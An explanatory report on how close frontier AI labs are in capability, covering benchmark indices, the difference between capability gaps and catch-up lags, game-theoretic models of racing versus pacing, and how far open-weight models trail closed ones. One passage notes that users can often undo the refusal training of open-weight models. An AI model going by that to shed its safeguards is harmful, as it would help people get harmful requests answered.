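# What convergence in frontier AI capabilities implies for competition between labs

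## What does it mean for AI labs to converge, and why might it matter?

Convergence in frontier AI means that the best models from different developers are becoming closer in capability. A model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer sets them by training the network on text, code and other data. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. American frontier labs include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). In China, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba train competing models.

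Labs with nearly equal capabilities might race harder, find that being first is worth little, or find it easier to agree on restraint. The outcome also matters outside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that a commercially driven race to the bottom can worsen the dangers of AI, including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems. He called for pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

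Labs keep the weights of a closed-weight model private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. They publish the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who has released the weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The paper therefore treats the delay between a closed model and an equally skilled open-weight model as time for the people who defend computer networks to prepare.

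Claims about which lab is ahead rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark follow an S-curve, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides into three parts. At first, models are far too weak for the test and do no better than guessing. Once they are near its level of difficulty, their scores rise with capability. When they are far too strong for it, they all score near 100 percent, and the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one.

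To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that together best predict all the scores. The scale has no ceiling. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between values are meaningful. A single number leaves out some information about ability, so a specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI.

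### Gap and lag

The capability gap is the difference between two developers' best models on a given date, measured in points on a stated scale. The catch-up lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. The two do not always rise and fall together, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level four months late, and the leader gains 2 points a month on some index. The follower then trails by 8 points. If the leader's pace doubles to 4 points a month, the leader gains 16 points over the next four months while the follower, still repeating the leader's earlier, slower progress, gains 8. The gap widens to 16 points and stays there, because both then gain 4 points a month. The follower is still four months behind, as it was throughout, but anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that it had lost ground.

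Saturation has the opposite effect. Suppose scores on a benchmark follow the S-curve 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (capability − 150))), so that a model of capability 150 scores 50 percent. A leader at 154 then scores about 65 percent and a follower at 146 about 35 percent. If both improve by 2 points a month, after eighteen months they are at 190 and 182 and score 99.8 and 99.2 percent. The gap in scores has shrunk from about 30 percentage points to 0.6, but the follower is still four months behind.

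When the speed of progress is steady, the gap is the lag multiplied by the speed. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up, with the frontier on the ECI advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had advanced by 6 points a year. A four-month lag therefore means a gap of 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

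A lag can also shrink while the gap holds steady or even grows. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that an AI project a few years or even months ahead might keep its lead while progress sped up, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough that its holder could take over the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused leads measured in secret ideas with leads measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

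His analogy is two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This represents a race in which every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

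The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking figure is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking figure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two agree only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. For example, a follower 8 points behind a leader that gained 2 points a month is four months behind on the backward-looking measure. If the follower gains only 1 point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

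Scores also jump from one release to the next, so two labs' models rarely match exactly. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 148 in January and one scoring 153 in April, and the follower releases one scoring 150 in July. The follower's lag is six months measured from the January model and three months measured from the April model. Analysts can report both as a range, or fit a smooth trend line to each side and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines but concedes that they hide a real break in the trend. Outsiders can also test only the models they can access. Epoch AI notes that the top closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest models out of caution, for business reasons or because of their rivals, so a measured gap may understate the true one.

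### A breakable tie, or fast copying

Equal scores today are compatible with two quite different situations.

In a breakable tie, the labs are level but one of them could still pull away. The usual argument is that a lab with a slightly better model uses it to do AI research and builds the next model sooner, so its advantage compounds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that this feedback would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. For example, if the leader's progress sped up from 2 points a month on the ECI to 20, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 80 points instead of 8. That is four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled competing blocs and found that they drift towards balance under some conditions,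 while under others feedback between capability, deployment and reinvestment makes the gap grow irreversibly.

Under fast copying, by contrast, no lab can keep a lead because others reproduce its advances within months. Sometimes learning that a breakthrough is possible is enough to make other labs work hard to reimplement it, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are big enough on their own to bring followers level. A follower can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

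A breakable tie and fast copying differ in what happens to a lab that gets ahead, and people disagree about that even when they imagine the same case. Parker Whitfill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the earlier models. Others replied that OpenAI would keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, or would limit how much work outsiders could run on it. One added that someone might well steal the weights, which would also end the lead. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the leading lab sells its best model, which helps rivals catch up, or keeps it private and gives up revenue.

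### Three hypotheses

The hypothesis of harder racing is that labs put in more effort when their capabilities are close. A lab far ahead can ease off and one far behind may give up, but when two are level, extra effort can decide which one wins. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear also leads to an arms race, because each side is more afraid of the other getting there first than of a catastrophe that would hit both.

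Convergence may also weaken the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from reaching a capability or a market before rivals. If rivals match every advance within four months, a lab can charge extra for each one only for that long before it has to compete on price. The shorter this period, the less reason a lab has to spend heavily on being first, unless a few months are enough to secure a permanent advantage.

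Convergence might also make coordination easier. Two equally capable labs give up roughly the same amount by slowing down together, and neither has to accept second place. A deal between unequal labs is harder because the leader would lose its lead by waiting, and the follower would have to give up hope of catching up. But either of two equal labs can also get ahead by breaking the agreement. By July 2026, many leaders of American AI companies thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

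The strength of each hypothesis depends on the kind of closeness between labs. If labs are tied but one could still pull ahead, a small extra effort could win everything, which favours racing, and the damage from a secret breach of an agreement might be irreversible. If labs are close because they copy each other quickly, a breach gains only a few months' advantage. But fast copying also lets more companies reach the frontier, and an agreement then has to bind all of them.

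### Racing as a game

Economists study such situations with game-theoretic models, which list the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. The best-known such model is the prisoner's dilemma, the one in Axios' headline. In the version below, two labs each choose to pace or to race, and each cell gives lab A's payoff first.

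| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so the only equilibrium is that both race and get 1 each. Both would prefer to pace and get 2 each, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose racing also creates a risk of disaster that lowers each lab's payoff by 1.5, whether one lab races or both do.

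| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| A races | 1.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B paces, A now does better to pace too, so mutual pacing has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium as well. If B races, the danger is there whatever A does, so the 1.5 appears on both sides of A's comparison and cancels out, and A is still better off racing. A similar cancellation leads to the pessimistic conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. With these payoffs, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

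In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) also found that racing and pacing can both be equilibria, but in a much richer game. Two firms adjust their speed at every moment, and the hazard, the rate at which a disaster may occur, depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Among the patterns they compare, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria in a middle range, and pacing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is high. The two-by-two table cannot reproduce the high-hazard result because each lab moves only once. In a game that unfolds over time, one firm can pause, which leaves its rival alone in the lead and in control of the danger, and this gives the rival its own reason to stop.

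These games leave out the distance between the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes it by modeling the race as a contest, in which each player's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other's. If both players pause, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the technological uncertainty. A player that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by a fixed factor. That factor is about 4.5 with the paper's value for the safety that a racing player keeps (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) and an illustrative σ of 0.1. Racing then raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent for a lab level with its rival, from 95 to 99 percent for a frontrunner far ahead, and from 5 to 19 percent for a laggard far behind. The gain is greatest when the players are close, and the largest rise, from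 32 to 68 percent, goes to a player somewhat behind.

The winner receives 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Leaving disasters aside, the gain from racing is therefore W times the rise in the chance of winning. All three hypotheses can be true at once, because closeness makes that rise larger, fast copying makes W smaller, and the product of the two measures how tempting it is to break an agreement to pause. If racing also carries some probability of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, a lab that is level with a pausing rival still gains from racing as long as that probability is below 39 percent when W is 1, or below about 3 percent when W is 0.1.

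## How close are the leading labs?

The leading labs' best models are much closer in capability than they were in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Google took about a year to catch up with that model. By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on the ECI, and Google had briefly led another index a few weeks earlier. How close the labs are, and whether they are still converging, depends on the measure. Three measures cover all the top developers: ratings from human votes on the Arena website, the ECI, and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

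### Ratings from human votes

On the Arena, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 25-point lead is expected to win about 54 percent of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0625))). To win three out of four, it needs a lead of about 190 points.

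According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI's top model had a rating of 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117. With that 205-point lead, OpenAI's model would be expected to win about 76 percent of comparisons. In the 2025 edition, the top four spanned about 97 points, so the first would beat the fourth 64 percent of the time. By March 2026 the top four were Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). With a 22-point lead, Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's 53 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an even split without hundreds of votes.

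Stanford HAI's summary of the ratings names six companies, but only four were within 25 points of each other. Anthropic was 54 points ahead of Alibaba (1,449) and 79 ahead of DeepSeek (1,424). Some press reports wrongly put all six companies within 25 points.

The same report gives the gap between the United States and China as a percentage. The best American model (1,503) led the best Chinese one (1,464) by 39 points, or 2.7 percent. That percentage is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so the Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The gap would then be 1.6 percent, or 8.4 percent if the Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead. In every case the American model would win about 56 percent of comparisons. The percentage also falls when all ratings drift upwards, even if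 the gap in points stays the same.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Elo gives a true scale of winning chances, but that it doesn't translate into anything besides beating others. A model that wins 54 percent of votes may be slightly better at everything, or much better at a few things that users seldom ask about. As all models' answers improve, users may also find it harder to tell which is better, and ratings would then converge even if capabilities did not.

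Labs can also tune their models specifically to raise their Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers can test or swap model variants on the Arena outside the public record. They also found that training on additional Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from the Arena. If every lab tunes its models to please the same voters, some of the convergence comes from that tuning.

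### How the ECI works and how precise it is

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as a combination of 41 benchmarks, and it uses no votes. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, funded and helped write the paper behind the method, but the index is an independent Epoch AI product.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the general form of the S-curve, which predicts that a model of capability C will score 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α. The estimates use only benchmark scores, not a model's developer, release date or training. Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can still be compared because those sets overlap.

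A benchmark's slope determines how well it separates similar models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Saturation makes the estimates less precise. *GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the step from 98 to 99.9 percent corresponds to 14 ECI points, more than the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A few badly written questions could therefore shift an estimate by several points. In a simplified version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, becomes 176, give or take 4, if the model scores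 95 percent on a nearly saturated benchmark.

Epoch AI publishes a range with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Under its current method, the range is a 90 percent credible interval, which has a 90 percent probability of containing the model's capability if the statistical assumptions hold. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.4 (155.8 to 167.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 (154.4 to 164.9), and Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). These intervals overlap for most of their length, so the scores don't establish which of the three models was best.

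Overlapping intervals also don't show that the models were equal. All three intervals extend about 8 points above the estimate but only 2 to 4 points below it, probably because the hardest benchmarks may be harder than they appear. If they are, the estimates for all the top models would rise together and their order would stay the same. Judging whether one model ranks above another requires an interval for the difference between them, which can be much narrower than the interval for either model.

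Larger gaps are still clear. At the end of 2024, the interval for OpenAI's o1 (139.8 to 148.7) did not overlap with the one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (130.4 to 137.9).

### Gaps and lags since GPT-4

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.0. Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months later, has 119.5, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released that December, has 116.9. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If the recent pace is 14 points a year, the earlier pace was a little over 7, and Claude 2 was about ten months of progress behind GPT-4. Google had passed GPT-4 by May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release, with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scores 127.3.

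The table shows what happened next. The spread is the distance between the highest and the lowest of the three labs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, 129.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.3 | 2.7 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), 134.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version), 132.8 | 10.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Claude Opus 4.1, 144.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.7 | 5.3 |
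| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 3.2 |

The three labs were as close in April 2026 as they had been in August 2024. In between, OpenAI pulled away with the first reasoning models, and the others took some months to follow.

The catch-up lag changed much less than the gap. At the end of December 2024, Google was 10 points behind, but its lag was less than four months because no lab had passed its level before 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. In early August 2025, Anthropic was only 5.3 points behind, but its lag was longer, at a little over four months. By the end of April 2026, the lag was a little over two months.

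A lab's lag also grows between its releases and drops on the day it releases a better model. On 17 November 2025, Google's best model was still at a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed seven months earlier. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took the lead. Anyone who had concluded from the lag on 17 November that Google was falling behind would have been wrong a day later.

A gap of 3 points can matter in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of this horizon when the ECI launched. If that still holds, the 3-point gap in April 2026 means that the leading model could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the third lab's model could.

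### Who has led, and for how long

Sorting the same scores by release date shows how often first place on the ECI passed from one lab to another. Epoch AI calculated the scores in spring 2026, so the order may not match which lab people thought was ahead at the time. The last row comes from the news site ProPakistani, which reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. This was Anthropic's first time at the top since June 2024.

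| Took the lead | Lab | Model | Margin over previous leader | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | under 1 | 84 days |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.7 | 194 days |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 22 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.2 | 84 days |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 0.2 | 29 days |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2.6 | 103 days |
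| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.7 | 70 days |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 14 days |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.1 | about 100 days |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | at most three months |

OpenAI held the lead for about 86 percent of the time between September 2024 and June 2026. It was usually slightly ahead, and three other labs were close enough to pass it occasionally. The lead changed hands ten times, but whenever Google or xAI took it, OpenAI regained it within a month.

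Half of the ten changes in the lead involved margins of about one point or less, well within the uncertainty. Some also depend on what counts as a model. GPT-5.4 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, which scored 156.1, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, Google would have kept its 2026 lead for nine weeks instead of two, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

In September 2026, the leading model depended on the ranking. According to *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the software vendor Improvado, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on the ECI, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led the Arena's ranking of agents with overlapping error bars, and the two were tied in Artificial Analysis's ranking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that by November these two models held the top two places on the ECI and were roughly level.

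The labs' ranking also depended on the measure earlier in the year. In March 2026, Anthropic came first and OpenAI fourth on the Arena, while on the ECI OpenAI came first, Google second and Anthropic third.

### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis averages a smaller set of tests, with fixed weights, into a single score. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the ranking from 7 June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 57.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max with 56.6. The best models from eight companies were within 10 points of each other.

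Anthropic lost first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to Google and regained it within three weeks in late 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Within days, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place with 60. By 17 November, Google was third again, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with about 62.

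Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests behind these scores, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The models tied for first in September scored 53, 8 points below June's leader, even though models had improved. When the company replaced the index again in October, the top model's lead over the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

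CritPt, one of the new tests, consists of 70 research-level physics questions, but the index now uses only 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the remaining questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 percent, a gap of 11 points. If both models solved all 30 omitted questions, the gap on the full test would be about 6 points. Removing questions that every model can answer therefore makes the labs look further apart.

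The choice of weights can also determine which lab ranks first. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 42 percent on FrontierCode, a test of real programming jobs, but 59 percent to Astra's 63 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Each test made up 15 percent of the index. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would also be defensible, and it would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in OpenAI's favour, enough to erase a one-point lead.

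A model's score also depends heavily on how much computation it may use. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. That 23-point range is far wider than the gap between the top labs. At their highest settings, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task, GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, cost $1.27. A customer with a fixed budget might therefore see a large gap between models that are nearly tied in the ranking. The ECI does not account for cost. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the effort setting.

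### Equal scores, unequal work

Labs that tie on an average score can still differ greatly in particular kinds of work. In the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, the top scores on the nine tests went to six models from five companies. Google ranked first at automating office software tasks and Moonshot at programming in a terminal, though both trailed overall.

The differences are wider still on tasks from actual jobs. Hong gave six models work that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard expected of an employee. None met it. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The work of one research group is a narrow sample, but it is less likely than a public benchmark to have shaped how the labs train their models.

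Models with similar ECI scores can also perform quite differently on freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare a model's work on commissioned projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. On the ECI, Fable 5 was about two points above GPT-5.5.

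By the ECI formula, going from 6.3 to 15.8 percent on a benchmark with a slope between 0.08 and 0.21 takes roughly 5 to 13 ECI points. The observed difference of about 2 points is much too small to explain the gap in scores. Anthropic's model must have been stronger at this sort of project than its general score implied, or better suited to the software that the testers used to run the models.

OpenAI does better on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. The paper found Fable 5.2 capable but expensive. Artificial Analysis also ranked Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes, but behind it in factual knowledge.

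So Anthropic and OpenAI are tied partly because their leads in different areas average out. Two labs with the same index score can each be clearly ahead in some of the markets where they compete. A customer who needs one kind of work may then have an obvious first choice, which makes the labs less interchangeable than their scores suggest.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Labs usually finish a model some time before they release it. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. If o3 is dated from its announcement, Google never led in the spring of 2025, because o3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The December version may have differed from the one OpenAI released, but the example shows that a few months' delay in release can make the lead appear to change.

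In 2026, Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI's public models at least two months before the rankings changed. In April, its best public model ranked third of the three labs on the ECI, but it had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and it immediately ranked first on the ECI. It is unknown whether Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI's unreleased models.

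In October 2026, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by posting 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Benchmarks could hardly have revealed such an advance, since GPT-6 Astra already scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. The manuscripts show that OpenAI had a model capable of this work, but they do not measure its lead over its rivals, because Anthropic or Google might have had such a model too. Epoch AI's table lists a Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased, with no ECI score.

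In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a lab that holds a model back for 3.6 months has privately had about twice the time horizon you would infer from its release schedule.

The public gaps would be about right if every lab waited equally long to release its models. But if two labs are level, and one releases its models at once while the other waits four months, the second will appear to be behind. With scores rising 14 ECI points a year, it will appear to trail by almost 5 points, more than the spread between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in April 2026. The labs know more than the public does, at least about their own models. Anthropic has adapted the code of Epoch AI's index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its internal scores are not comparable with the public ones.

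### How much of the convergence is real?

The gap between the leading labs has narrowed too much since 2023 for measurement error to explain it. OpenAI's expected share of wins against Google on the Arena fell from 76 percent to about half. On the ECI, Google took fourteen months to pass GPT-4. From late 2024 to spring 2026, neither Google nor Anthropic fell more than about seven months behind, and both were usually much closer. xAI, a newcomer, also joined them at the top, but only for a month.

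The evidence that the labs have kept converging since 2024 is weaker. The Arena spread fell from 97 points to 22 in about a year, and the ECI spread fell by two thirds between December 2024 and April 2026. But both comparisons start soon after OpenAI pulled ahead with reasoning models. Measured from August 2024, the ECI spread has not narrowed. The labs seem to stay within a few months of each other, with one occasionally breaking away and the rest catching up.

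The apparent ties of 2026 owe more to how models are measured than to real parity. A lead of one or two points is weak evidence of which lab is ahead, and the order changes with the choice of tests, weights and budget. On real projects, models with nearly equal scores have differed by a factor of two or more. A private lead as long as the seven months that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview in one skill would match the longest public lag between the three labs since late 2024.

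## How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

In 2026, the best open-weight models reached a given level of capability roughly three to eight months after the best closed ones. That delay is how long the leading labs can offer a capability before a downloadable model matches it. Most of the top open models come from Chinese labs, so people often cite the same figures as China's lag behind the United States. Estimates vary with the tests, the rule for matching an open model to a closed one, and even the day of measurement.

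### From scores to months

To estimate the lag, analysts take the best open-weight model on a given date and look up when closed models first reached its score. In Epoch AI's table from spring 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6. No closed model has exactly that score, but OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, so the lag is 5.0 months if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro and 8.4 months if it is matched to GPT-5. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

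scaling01 made the same comparison for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, and also measured the distance between trend lines for American and Chinese models. The results are in months.

| Index | Next model above | Next model below | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The trend lines give longer lags, probably because K3 scored above the line for earlier Chinese models. But the choice of index affects the estimated lag more than the matching rule does. Measurement error also affects it. K3's preliminary ECI was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 would match GPT-5.2, then seven months old, at the bottom of that interval and GPT-5.5, then less than three months old, at the top.

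Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by refitting the ECI many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Epoch AI applied this rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The average rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

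The average gap over the same days was 8 ECI points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. If the frontier advances by 14 points a year, that gap is almost seven months of progress. The six-month figure fits this better than the headline figure of four months, which resolves uncertainty in favor of open models.

The estimated lag also depends on whether analysts measure it on release days or average it over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer publishes the weights to the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November.

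If no better open model came out between those two, the lag grew from 95 days to about 194, then fell to 64 when the second was released. The average lag over that period would be nearly five months, even though neither model was much more than three months behind at release.

### Why the Arena gap reopened

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The later figures of four months and 8 points are slightly worse for open models, but they cover only five months, while the first estimate covers almost three years. The difference is too small to establish a trend.

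Stanford's AI Index shows a much larger change. On the Arena, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 percent in August 2024 and by 3.3 percent in March 2026. Percentages of Elo ratings mean little, but the lead grew from about 7 points to about 48, so the open model's expected share of wins against the closed one fell from 49 to 43 percent.

Both findings can hold because the Arena figures measure a gap in scores, while Epoch AI's headline figure measures a lag in time. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of summer 2024, 71 days behind at release. Capabilities were then improving by about 7 ECI points a year, so that lag amounted to a gap of 1.4 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points, which is more than three times as large even though the lag is less than twice as long.

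The dates also exaggerate the change. August 2024 was a month after Llama 3.1 was released and a month before OpenAI's first reasoning models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships, but the next round of Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, didn't arrive until April. The gap also widened unevenly. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the best open and closed models were level on the Arena for nearly a year after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and then the gap reopened.

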